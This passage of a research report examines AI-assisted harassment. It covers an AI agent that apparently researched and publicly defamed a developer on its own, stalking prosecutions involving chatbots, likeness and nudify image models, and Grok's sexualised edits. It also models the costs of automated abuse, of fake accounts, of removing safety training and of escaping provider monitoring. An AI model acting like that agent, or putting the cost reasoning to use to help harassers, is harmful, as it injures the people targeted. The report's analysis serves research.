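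He considers the exact degree of autonomy less important than the fact that the attack happened, because someone could produce the same behaviour on purpose. He is right about what a deliberate harasser could do, but the degree of autonomy matters for how common such attacks will become. If people have to order them, their number depends on how many people want to hurt someone. If agents sometimes launch them unprompted, it also depends on how many poorly supervised agents are running, and the targets could be people nobody wanted to harm.

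### One attacker with a hundred agents

In his second post, Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could research, defame and blackmail thousands of people. His case shows that software can carry out several of the necessary steps in sequence. The agent picked him as a target, looked into his past, wrote a tailored accusation and published it where his colleagues would see it. A stalker would once have needed an evening or two to do this to each victim.

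The case doesn't show that the method works on a large scale. It involved one agent and one main attack on one person, whereas a harassment campaign is a repeated effort. To look like separate people, a hundred agents would need at least a hundred accounts. They would also need readers, and most of the agents could expect far less attention than Shambaugh's story drew.

The attack persuaded some people. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. That figure is only a rough impression, since it covers only comments he happened to come across. Still, a single well-written accusation seems to have won over readers who, like most people who read an accusation, didn't know the background.

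Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He already knew that an AI agent had written the post, so he had no reason to fear that an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He had removed his details from the companies that sell personal data, and he could spend hours drafting a reply the same day. Someone without those advantages could have found the post frightening.

A reader commenting under the fourth post wrote that a stalker had programmed 300 bots with her personal information and set them to insult her, and that she had shut down whole accounts as a result. If this is true, one person produced a flood of abuse that would normally take many people. But nobody has verified the comment, and she doesn't say what software the bots used. A simple program with a list of insults and her details could have done much of it without a language model.

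### Encouragement, threats and other prosecutions

Groups also encourage their members, and one American stalker seems to have sought encouragement from a chatbot. Brett Dadig of Whitehall, Pennsylvania, pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). He committed the crimes from May to November 2025. Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* reports that he had 11 victims in more than five states and called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend".

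In the indictment, prosecutors alleged that Dadig threatened women on his podcast, and that he claimed ChatGPT had encouraged him to continue it and to visit more gyms to meet women (Ward, *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*). He may have exaggerated the encouragement, or left out what he had told the chatbot about himself.

Dadig used ChatGPT, a hosted model, and nothing suggests that he needed an altered one. Someone who asks whether to ignore critics and keep making a podcast isn't obviously asking for help with a crime, so a model that refuses every request to write a threat can still give a stalker bad advice. Because the model was hosted, the provider would at least have had a record of the conversations.

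In a third American case, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He harassed his victims with phone calls, voicemails, text messages and online posts, but it isn't clear whether he used any of these tools to write his threats. He is the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images without consent.

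Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) links the AI tools to sexual images, and the defendant made more than 700 of them. He may have made the threats of violence without AI. The term "web-based" suggests that the models ran on someone else's servers, but some could still have been open-weight models offered through a website. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, 404 Media reported.

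The three convicted men each worked alone and used AI for different purposes. Florence used chatbots that talked to strangers, Strahler used AI tools to make pictures, and Dadig says his chatbot encouraged him. None of them seems to have used AI to write large numbers of abusive messages, the part of a harassment campaign that language models are best suited to. Lone abusers may have little use for this because they know their victims and can frighten them with a few words, or they may be doing it without being discovered.

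### Why so few cases come to light

In mid-November 2026, Matias (2026), who researches online communities, asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. He gave the example of the attack on Shambaugh nine months earlier, and expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common.

The AI Incident Database has entries on both Florence and Shambaugh, but it relies on incidents becoming public. Roughly 100 of the 10,000 women in Incogni's survey reported AI impersonation, deepfakes or AI-assisted stalking and monitoring. Even if many of them were wrong about AI being involved, the prosecutions described here are a tiny fraction of all cases.

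Victims rarely learn what software an abuser used. Shambaugh knew because the agent's website identified it as an AI, but a stalker has no reason to disclose using one. A threatening message looks much the same whether a person wrote it, copied it from ChatGPT or generated it with an uncensored model at home. Many victims also don't know who sent the message, which is more urgent for them than how it was written.

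Investigators may not learn which model an abuser used either. Federal agents searched Florence's home and examined his devices, and the resulting statement of facts covers his passwords, internet searches and phone wallpapers but doesn't name the models behind his chatbots. Prosecutors had to prove that he had stalked these women, which didn't require knowing which model had produced a particular sentence.

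If the abuser ran the model at home, no provider has a record of the requests. Police would have to seize the computer while the model or the saved conversations were still on it. Even then, finding an uncensored model on someone's laptop wouldn't prove that the model had written a particular threat, because people download such models for many other reasons. Hosted models can also leave incomplete records. Each provider that MJ Rathbun's operator used would have seen only part of what the agent did.

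Many cases never get as far as a search. Experts told Michigan Public that prosecuting abuse involving AI is becoming harder, and a case that police drop may leave no public record. Cases that reach court can give a misleading impression of AI's importance. The Justice Department put AI in its headlines about Florence and Strahler, although Florence had stalked women for about 15 years before his first known chatbot and Strahler made threats by phone. Court papers would be much more useful for measuring AI's contribution if they recorded which model a defendant used and which messages it generated.

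## Image models tuned to one person's likeness

Florence and Strahler both made fake sexual images. Fine-tuning can target one person more directly in images than in text. A text model that Padhi and colleagues fine-tuned on harassment became more abusive towards anyone who used it, whereas a likeness model is made to depict one real person.

### Three ways to make a fake picture

A general image model learns from a huge collection of captioned pictures to generate new pictures from written descriptions. It can draw a woman at a desk, but not a particular accountant from Leeds, because it has probably never processed a labelled picture of her. Even famous people can be difficult. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that one popular family of open-weight models depicted named individuals poorly without further fine-tuning.

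A likeness model is usually a low-rank add-on trained on photographs of one person. It links a name or code word to that person's face and body. Anyone with the file can generate as many images of the person as they like, in any scene they can describe, without having a photograph.

Editing a photograph requires no such training, because the likeness comes from the photograph itself. The user supplies one picture and asks for a change, such as different clothes, and the model redraws part of it. Some newer models can also turn a single photograph into a short video.

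### The Oxford count

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted likeness models on Civitai, a site where people share image models. After checking that the tag "Celebrity" nearly always meant a realistic depiction of an identifiable person, they collected the records of every model whose uploader had used it. By December 2024 there were 34,439 such models, with 14,908,183 total downloads. The paper's introduction slightly overstates the downloads as more than 15 million.

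Each model was downloaded about 430 times on average. The hundred most popular models accounted for roughly 10% of all downloads. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model, while one person had uploaded 975.

The number of models intended for sexual images is harder to estimate. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people at the time but allowed models of their likenesses, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit labels. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could judge a model's purpose only from its description.

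The widely quoted finding that 96% of likeness models depict women comes from a smaller set. The researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, another model-sharing site, and identified about 2,080 as likeness models. According to the published totals, 2,008 of 2,083 models depict women, but the rows above them add up to 2,006 of 2,081, which is also 96.4%.

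*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) applies the 96% figure to all of the nearly 35,000 models, although nobody had checked the gender of most of the people depicted. The figure is probably close, since 6,883 models in the full set were tagged "female" and 99 were tagged "male", and 97 of the 100 most downloaded depicted a woman.

### People who are not famous

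Hawkins and colleagues did not count the models that depicted people who weren't famous. They found 1,165 "Celebrity" models with an Instagram tag, and fewer with tags for other social networks, but many influencers are famous. Their one specific example of someone who isn't famous is a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The study's method would also miss most private targets. Someone who makes a model of a former partner has little reason to publish it, let alone tag it "Celebrity". The smaller set also left out Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads, and a model of an unknown person would rarely reach that number. The study is good evidence of a large public supply of celebrity models, but it provides very little evidence of how often people make models of colleagues, neighbours or former partners.

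Some people have tried to pay for such models. In November 2023, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described a paid request on Civitai for a model of a private person with no significant online presence. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 paid requests posted there between October 2023 and January 2025. They found 323 for depictions of real people, 289 of them women, and classed 24 of the 323 as explicit. Actors were the largest group.

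Requests of all kinds on the site paid about $5 to $6 on average, so lack of skill was not much of an obstacle for someone willing to ask in public. In four cases, the requester claimed to be the person depicted or that person's spouse, but nobody could verify this.

### Later counts

The collection behind the Oxford total is no longer intact. Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would remove the models, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

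In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models advertised for purposes that the sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, of which 935 offered the likeness of a real person. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier count of 34,439 likeness models, because they searched for 99 keywords such as "nudify", which would miss a model labelled only with an actress's name, and counted versions and copies separately. In 16 cases, the developer said the training pictures included social media posts by the online creator the model depicted.

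Only one of the 23,947 models fell into the category of hate, harassment and extremism. As with text models, people seldom advertise a model for harassment, but a likeness model can be used for it even if its description doesn't mention harassment.

### Grok

In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began producing sexualised images in large numbers. Users could ask it to alter a photograph already on X, and Grok posted the result in the same public thread. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

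The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that 65% of the images, or about 3 million, were sexualised, counting images of men and children as well. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that the estimate covered 29 December to 8 January and relied on a random sample of 20,000 images. An estimated 23,000 of the sexualised images showed children. With a sample that large, chance would shift the 65% by less than one percentage point, so the gap between the two estimates must come mainly from differences in which images were counted as sexualised and which people were included.

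X restricted Grok's image tools on 9 and 14 January. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) then sampled public conversations from 19 February to 27 March. An AI model screened 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image, and a person checked the 2,643 it flagged. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05% of those screened, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had made it. In 57 of those, the user claimed to be the person pictured.

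The restrictions probably had some effect, since 3% is far below 65%. But the nonprofit counted every sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, and they had no comparable sample from before the restrictions.

A small number of people made many of the requests. Of the 839 users involved, 170 had more than one confirmed case, and together they accounted for 56.2% of the total. The nine most active users accounted for 20.3%, or about 34 cases each in just over five weeks. The most common request, in 60.4% of cases, was to make someone's clothing more revealing. Many of these requests look like ordinary photo editing to anyone who can't see the picture.

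Fontana and colleagues point out that to make and spread such an image, an abuser used to have to find a tool, obtain a photograph, produce the image in private and then distribute it. Grok combined these steps in one public reply. Distribution may matter most for harassment, because a likeness model on a home computer produces a file that someone still has to deliver.

### Nudify services

A nudify service is a website, app or chat bot that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as $0.06 per image. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) identified 54 such services in posts on six Reddit forums between June and November 2025. They also cite investigations that found more than 100 in Apple's and Google's app stores.

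Apple and Google have begun removing apps that openly advertise this use, but ordinary face-swapping apps can produce similar results. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) audited such apps in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* and found most of them unsafe.

General photo-editing tools attract the same demand. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics' audit of tools on Hugging Face, found that 73% of monitored requests were sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone, which is about 61% of all monitored requests. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the audit also found that users can compare, benchmark and optimise tools on the site that can generate sexual deepfakes.

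### Whether fine-tuning still matters

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models posed a considerable marginal risk for sexual images, partly because people could fine-tune them to depict a specific person. Someone who wants to humiliate a coworker now needs only one photograph and a service that will alter it.

Cui and colleagues provide the best evidence of how people's choice of target has changed. They collected posts from a 4chan board where users ask for sexual images and others make them. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 images and videos, of which 55.8% depicted non-celebrities. They counted influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities.

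The 55.8% figure is uncertain because the AI system that separated celebrities from other people was right on 88 of 100 test images. The true share could be higher or lower, and might not be a majority. Cui and colleagues contrast the figure with 4.7% in earlier research, but they note that the site studied there allowed only celebrity targets, so some of the apparent shift must come from studying a different site.

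The researchers infer that people use likeness models mainly to depict celebrities, and single photographs to depict everyone else. Among images whose source they traced, one open-weight model produced 36.4% of those showing celebrities and 18.2% of the others. Users had also shared 864 sexual likeness models, nearly all of female celebrities. The choice of model differed much less between the two groups for videos, which need only a single photograph. The inference is reasonable, but the researchers couldn't observe how users made any particular picture.

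The same pattern appears in the 4chan community that Medeiros and colleagues studied, where users concentrate on making images themselves. They found 156 likeness files depicting 141 female celebrities. They labelled 6,098 posts as requests for celebrities and 190 as requests for private individuals. But they analysed only text, so they would have missed a private target who appeared only in an attached photograph.

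| Source | What they examined | Share depicting women | Share depicting private or non-famous people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | About 2,080 likeness models, to December 2024 | 96% | Not counted |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 323 paid requests for real people, to January 2025 | 89% | Not counted |
| Medeiros and colleagues | 6,288 requests in a 4chan community, 2025 | Not counted | 3% |
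| Cui and colleagues | 24,105 images and videos on a 4chan board, 2026 | Not counted | 55.8% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 1,526 Grok conversations, 2026 | 80.9% | 22.7% |

The Grok figure for private individuals is unreliable because the AI model that assigned people's public roles was right only 52% of the time. Still, Grok could alter these people's pictures without anyone first training a model on them.

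Fine-tuning still matters when a model isn't tuned to one person. Of the 1,451 sexual models that users had shared on the board Cui and colleagues studied, about 40% were tuned to a type of scene or body rather than to an individual. Cui and colleagues also describe how a model fine-tuned for undressing can work from a single photograph. Someone has to fine-tune such a model only once, and harassers can then use it against any target without knowing how to fine-tune one themselves.

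Wang and colleagues tested how much more harmful this kind of fine-tuning makes a model's pictures. They gave harmful prompts to 170 fine-tuned models and to 18 of the general models they were built on, and an AI judge rated the pictures' harmfulness from 1 to 5. The general models averaged 3.07. The fine-tuned models averaged 3.42 on prompts that matched their advertised purpose, or 3.49 with the code words their developers recommended. This was a modest increase over general models that already produced harmful pictures. The ratings covered violence and other subjects as well as sex, and did not measure whether a face resembled its target.

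A likeness model still has advantages for someone who wants many pictures of the same person in new situations, and it keeps working if X or a nudify service blocks the user. But making one takes skill, and help is unreliable. In the community that Medeiros and colleagues studied, only 62 of 17,702 image requests received an image. They suggest that this pushes people either to learn the technique or to pay a nudify service. Most people with a grudge against one person would probably choose the service.

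### Harm to the people depicted

Much of the evidence on harm concerns sexual images in general, whether real or fake. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study, based on interviews with 75 people, that found effects beyond immediate distress, including broken relationships, isolation and a sense of existential threat. Fontana and colleagues did not study what happened to the people in the Grok pictures.

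A target may know that a picture is fake, but other people may not, and some will use it against her anyway. Viewers of Florence's pictures, for example, threatened the professor. Their threats didn't depend on how he had made the pictures, so a likeness model would probably have made little difference to her.

Many other targets may never find out, although anyone could save a picture and send it to them years later. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, pictures of private people rarely left the thread where they first appeared, so the number of pictures is a poor guide to how many people have suffered distress. Targets were more likely to find out about Grok's replies, which appeared in public and often on the network where the target had posted the original photograph.

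### Campaigns and single acts

The 4chan board is organised in that some users request pictures and a small group of others supplies them. One member of that group made 780 items. But a harassment campaign also requires repeated abuse of the same person. Cui and colleagues found pictures of one celebrity in 38 threads, while most private people appeared in only a few items. For private targets, the board seems more like a free service for individual abusers than a harassment campaign. What those abusers do with the pictures afterwards is unknown.

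Politicians are among the targets. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes a user who published more than a dozen likeness models for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around politics. Hugging Face also hosted a tool for generating nude images of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who spoke publicly in 2024 about how such images affected her. One person with a collection of models can supply a harassment campaign, but Transformer doesn't report that anyone used these models in one.

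The evidence on journalists is less specific because the UN Women survey's figure for AI-assisted violence combines deepfake images with other kinds of abuse. The figure can't show how many journalists faced sexual images or whether the images were part of a campaign.

Most known cases among pupils involve nudify tools. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. One North American case had more than 60 alleged victims. One pupil with an app can produce pictures of dozens of classmates in an evening, so a large number of victims alone is not evidence of an organised campaign. A case becomes one if other pupils keep circulating the pictures to torment the same person.

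## What automation saves a harassment campaign

Most of the harassers described so far managed without AI, some for years. A model would mainly save them work. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) estimated how much propagandists could save by having a model write their social media posts. The same calculation can be done for abusive messages, although harassers differ from propagandists in ways that change the result.

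### The price of a message

Suppose a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L messages in that time, so each message costs w/L. With a model, the writer only has to review drafts, which is α times as fast. Each draft then costs w/(αL) in wages plus a small amount, c, for computing. If a share p of the drafts is good enough to use, the reviewer has to go through 1/p drafts on average to get one usable message. That message costs

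(w/(αL) + c) / p

and the model saves money whenever this is less than w/L.

A writer who earns $10 an hour and produces 10 messages an hour costs $1 per message. If reviewing is five times as fast as writing, the same person can review 50 AI-generated drafts an hour, at $0.20 each. Computing adds only 0.06 to 2.4 cents per draft in Musser's estimates, so this example leaves it out. A usable message then costs $0.33 if 60% of drafts are usable, or $0.21 if 96% are.

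Those two values of p are roughly the attack success rates of the original and fine-tuned Llama models in the experiment by Padhi and colleagues. On these figures, switching from a person to the unmodified model saves 67 cents a message, about five-sixths of the total saving, and fine-tuning saves another 12 or 13 cents.

A lone harasser pays no wages, so the time saved matters more than the money. A thousand messages would take 100 hours to write by hand, 33 hours to review if the unmodified model drafted them, and 21 hours if the fine-tuned one did. People who enjoy the work, as some members of a mob presumably do, may not mind the hours.

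Musser estimated wages and output from press reports on Russian troll farms, where writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and were expected to produce 5 to 25 posts in that time. A post written by a person cost 44 cents on average. Across 10,000 random combinations of the uncertain values, a model began to save money once about a quarter of its drafts were usable, although the threshold could plausibly lie between 12% and 51%. The threshold depends mostly on how much faster a person can review a post than write one. Someone who reviews five times as fast as they write can discard almost four in five drafts and still break even.

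### What counts as a usable draft

Attack success rates only roughly approximate p, because they are measured over whole conversations, while a reviewer judges drafts one at a time. Another estimate of p is the rate of insults in the models' later messages, which is about one in eight for the original Llama and two in three for the fine-tuned version. With that estimate, a usable message would cost $1.60 with the original model, which is more than writing it by hand, and $0.30 with the fine-tuned one, so the entire saving would come from fine-tuning.

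That probably exaggerates the difference, because the models in that experiment were playing a part in a conversation, and a harasser could ask for an insult directly. Unmodified models often go along with hostile requests. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four small models reply to 180 Reddit discussions in the voices of eight political characters, some of them aggressive, sarcastic or condescending. All four ran on ordinary computers, and none of their 11,520 replies was a refusal. But these characters argued about politics, and models would probably refuse more often if asked to threaten a named person.

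A model that doesn't refuse can still produce unusable drafts. In Olejnik's experiment, only 3% to 25% of direct replies, depending on the model, came within a fifth of the requested length. A propagandist may need posts of a certain length that fit a character's views, while a harasser can use almost any hurtful message. If the same model refuses neither task, it may therefore produce usable drafts more often for harassment than for propaganda.

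The value of α is just as uncertain. Musser assumed a range from 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers who accept or reject suggested code. Typing a five-word insult takes hardly any longer than reading one and deciding whether to send it, so the low end seems more realistic for short abuse. The table shows how this affects a message that costs $1 to write by hand.

| Usable share of drafts | Cost if reviewing is 5 times as fast as writing | Cost if reviewing is twice as fast |
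|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | $1.60 | $4.00 |
| 60% | $0.33 | $0.83 |
| 96% | $0.21 | $0.52 |

When reviewing a message is only twice as fast as writing one, the unmodified model saves 17 cents if 60% of its output is usable, and fine-tuning saves another 31 cents. So for short messages that somebody checks, fine-tuning may save more than the unmodified model does. With these usable shares, the unmodified model accounts for more of the savings once reviewing is over about 2.3 times as fast as writing, which seems likely for long accusations and invented stories.

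Comparing a model with a person who writes every message from scratch may overstate what automation saves. Propagandists have long posted one handwritten message from many accounts, a tactic that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls CopyPasta. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a 2022 study found that about €10 bought 200 fake comments, or 5 cents each. Such comments are probably generic, but a harasser who wanted only volume could buy them for less than the cost of reviewing machine drafts. A model adds variety, which matters because copied messages are easy for a target to filter and for a platform to link to each other.

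### Sending messages without review

If nobody reviews the drafts, the only cost is computing, which comes to at most $24 per thousand messages and possibly less than $1. Musser expected most propagandists to keep a reviewer, but thought full automation could work for campaigns meant to distract people, where the quality of each post matters little. Quality also matters little when the aim is to flood a target with abuse.

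Fine-tuning saves almost no money at these prices, but it affects what the target receives. If 60% of unreviewed messages are usable, 400 of every 1,000 would fail, compared with 40 if 96% are usable. Many failures would not hurt the harasser, but others could expose the operation, as when the reply network on X posted fragments of its own instructions. A victim who gets a chatbot's polite refusal among the threats learns that a program is writing the messages.

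A second model can do some of the reviewing. Olejnik used one to grade every reply, about 115,000 checks. This replaces most of the labour with computing, so an operator could discard two drafts in five at little extra cost. Automated review also makes fine-tuning less valuable. However, no person rated the replies or checked the grades, so it isn't known how many bad replies the grader would have let through.

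Human review seems to improve propaganda. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an experiment in which articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020, were nearly as persuasive as real foreign propaganda. Musser notes that with light copyediting, the GPT-3 articles could be more persuasive than the originals. Harassers have less to gain from editing, because a clumsy threat can still frighten someone.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

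The best measurements from a real operation come from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which examined the 22,889 articles that DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site mostly copied articles word for word from other, largely partisan outlets. It then used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them, and a few articles still contained the model's notes about the slant the operators had requested.

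After the switch to AI, the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues used a busier earlier period for comparison because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. If the same number of people ran the site throughout, the labour per article fell by 58%. This is reasonably close to the saving of about 67% that Musser predicts for a model with a usable share of 75%. But the site's staffing and costs are unknown, and Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes at the same time.

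The model had replaced copying, which was already quick, so faster writing can't explain the increase. The leaked notes suggest it came from other uses of AI. The operators also used AI to score articles by importance, probably to help choose which ones to publish, and to translate Russian state media into English. This let them draw on more sources, and a statistical measure of topic variety rose from 0.29 to 0.45. In a harassment campaign, the equivalent would be a model that reads everything a target posts and picks out what to attack.

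Wack and colleagues also surveyed 880 Americans, who read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch to AI. Both sets of articles persuaded readers, and although the AI-assisted ones were slightly less persuasive, the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. Using a hosted model, the operators therefore produced more with no measurable loss of quality. The study did not examine fine-tuned models or abuse.

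### Accounts

Musser models only the cost of writing, and notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more. Most platforms text a code to confirm that a new account's owner has a phone. Sellers offer these verifications in bulk, and *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) presents an index of their daily prices, covering more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

In the year to July 2025, verifying an account cost $0.26 on average in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The University of Cambridge attributes these higher prices to the price of SIM cards and rules on photo ID. A high price in one country gives its residents little protection on Facebook or X, where harassers can use accounts registered anywhere. WhatsApp and Telegram show the user's phone number, so a foreign account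 is easier to spot.

| Platform | Average price of a verification |
|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 |
| X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok and LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that "the costs are absolutely trivial." Verifying 500 accounts on X would cost about $50. That is much less than the $208 to $333 it costs to produce 1,000 reviewed messages in the example above. But it is at least twice the computing cost of 1,000 unreviewed messages, so accounts become the main expense once a harasser stops reviewing.

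The listed prices understate the cost, because many verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. A buyer who had to pay the first seller for failures would spend almost five times the listed price per verified account. The price also covers only opening an account, and someone still has to give it a name, a picture and a plausible history.

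Platforms then remove some of the accounts. In a 2024 experiment, NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, bought fake engagement from commercial sellers and found that most platforms struggled to remove the accounts behind it. X did better than most and removed half of those identified. The campaign against Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days, but new verifications for all of them would have cost only about $20, at 10 cents each.

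A ban hurts a propagandist more than a harasser. The propagandist loses followers who may have taken months to attract, but a harasser can insult someone just as effectively from a new account, unless the target blocks messages from strangers. Accounts cost the same whichever model writes the messages, so including them makes the savings from fine-tuning a smaller share of the total cost.

### Personalised, foreign-language and persistent abuse

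A detailed accusation that draws on a target's past might take half an hour to write, which costs $5 at the same wage of $10 an hour. If someone can review a generated draft in three minutes, each draft costs 50 cents, and if 60% of drafts are usable, each finished message costs 83 cents. Automation would then save more than $4 on the message, compared with 67 cents on an ordinary one. It may therefore help tailored abuse more than crude abuse. Stalkers who already know their victims would save less because they have little research to do.

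Fine-tuning is probably most useful when a message has to sound like a particular person. Iofinova and colleagues cite two studies in which fine-tuning a model on someone's writing produced better imitations than giving the model samples to copy. In one of them, the fine-tuned model did better even than a stronger model that was given samples. But samples may be good enough, as they apparently were for the group that used Claude to impersonate an Iranian activist.

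Models also help harassers write in languages they don't know well. Stilted phrasing and badly translated idioms have often exposed foreign propagandists. Musser expects models to make fewer such mistakes, though they may still fail to match how a small community talks. A harasser who can't read the target's language can't review the drafts, and has to rely on the model or pay someone who can.

For a lone harasser, automation may make the most difference to persistence. Sending a message every ten minutes for 30 days takes 4,320 messages. A person writing 10 an hour would need 432 hours, or almost eleven 40-hour weeks. Generating the same number of drafts costs at most $104 in computing. Few people would keep up such a campaign by hand, even with a strong grudge, and nobody could do it around the clock because they would need to sleep. The harasser would still need enough accounts to keep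 sending messages through a month of blocks and bans.

### What privacy is worth

Musser's model also puts a value on escaping a provider's monitoring. Suppose the provider of a hosted model detects misuse in a share λ of drafts, and each detection costs the operator P dollars' worth of time to open a new account. Monitoring then adds λP to the cost of each draft. If p₁ is the usable share for the hosted model and p₂ the share for an open one, the hosted model remains cheaper as long as

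λP < (w/(αL) + c) × (p₁ − p₂) / p₂

Musser assumes that dealing with a ban takes up between half an hour and two hours of work. At the midpoint and $10 an hour, a ban costs the operator $12.50. If 96% of the hosted model's drafts are usable and 60% of the open model's are, the right-hand side is $0.12, so the hosted model is cheaper unless the provider detects more than about one draft in a hundred. If fine-tuning raises the open model to 96% as well, the hosted model loses its only advantage in this example. The right-hand side then falls to zero, and any monitoring makes the open model cheaper.

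The operator still has to recover the cost of fine-tuning. Musser considered a $600 project that made an open model as good as a hosted one whose provider detects one output in a thousand. The project paid for itself after about 130,000 outputs, far more than a campaign against one person would normally need. The break-even point is proportional to the initial cost, so it would be about 540 outputs at $2.50, the price of removing a large model's safety training in 2024. This comparison favors the cheaper option, because Musser's $600 was also meant to improve the writing. Someone who downloads a ready-made uncensored model spends only the time it takes to install.

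P leaves out the risk that the provider's records may reach the police, which matters most to many private abusers. A stalker with a job and a family might accept much worse drafts to avoid that risk. But Florence and Dadig both used chatbots run by companies. Musser doubts that propagandists always choose the cheapest method, and suggests that ease of use influences them more than a model's abilities. The same seems true of these two men, who may never have thought about the records.

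### Whether harassment needs an audience

A harasser may need only one reader, whereas propaganda fails if hardly anyone reads it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) notes that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Most of the AI campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed also drew little public response.

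Wikipedia provides good evidence that abuse can work without a large audience. Each editor has a talk page for messages from other editors, which few other people have reason to read. In *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023), Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier analysed 57 million comments on these pages in six languages. They measured how much editors' activity changed after a toxic comment and subtracted the change among similarly active editors who had received an ordinary comment. On the English site, the difference was 1.2 fewer active days over the next 100 days. In the other languages, it ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 fewer days.

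About one lost day in a hundred is a small average effect, but the study measured single comments rather than campaigns. The average also doesn't show that some editors left for good. New editors who received a toxic comment after their first or second contribution were much less likely to continue. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that a wider quarrel could have caused both the comment and the drop in activity, but editors have also said in surveys that harassment made them stop.

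Studies of public figures also link online abuse to withdrawal. Wang, Umashankar and colleagues (2025), in *The Chilling*, sorted Twitter replies to journalists into those from attackers, supporters and bystanders, and found that journalists tended to post more slowly after attacks. *Online Misogyny Against Female Candidates in the 2022 Brazilian Elections* (2024) cites a British study in which politicians of both sexes who received more online abuse were more likely to stand down during the 2019 campaign. Both findings are correlations, and much of the abuse was public, so part of the effect may have come from public humiliation.

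Abuse may also hurt people who know it comes from a machine. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Zadro and colleagues in which people played catch on a screen with two other characters, who soon stopped throwing them the ball. The players felt angry and excluded even when they knew that a scripted computer program controlled the other characters. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) studied users' accounts of unwanted sexual behaviour by the companion chatbot Replika, and concluded that the emotional toll was no smaller than if the harasser had been human. These users had chosen to talk to the chatbot, so someone whom a stranger attacks with one may react differently.

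Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to make such abuse worse. They describe thousands of AI characters that look like spontaneous critics and adapt to the target's responses. They suggest the target might leave public life before anyone realizes the critics are fake. No documented case comes close to what they predict.

Some unread campaigns probably do fail. A message can't frighten someone who never opens it, and people under heavy attack often mute their notifications or hand their accounts to a friend. After the first few hundred insults, another hundred may add very little, so being able to send more messages cheaply could be worth less to a harasser than the cost model implies. Some targets also carry on despite the abuse. Women politicians in Canada, Britain and the United States have told researchers that they refuse to give in, but many of them believe they have to endure the abuse,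 so their persistence doesn't show that it is harmless.

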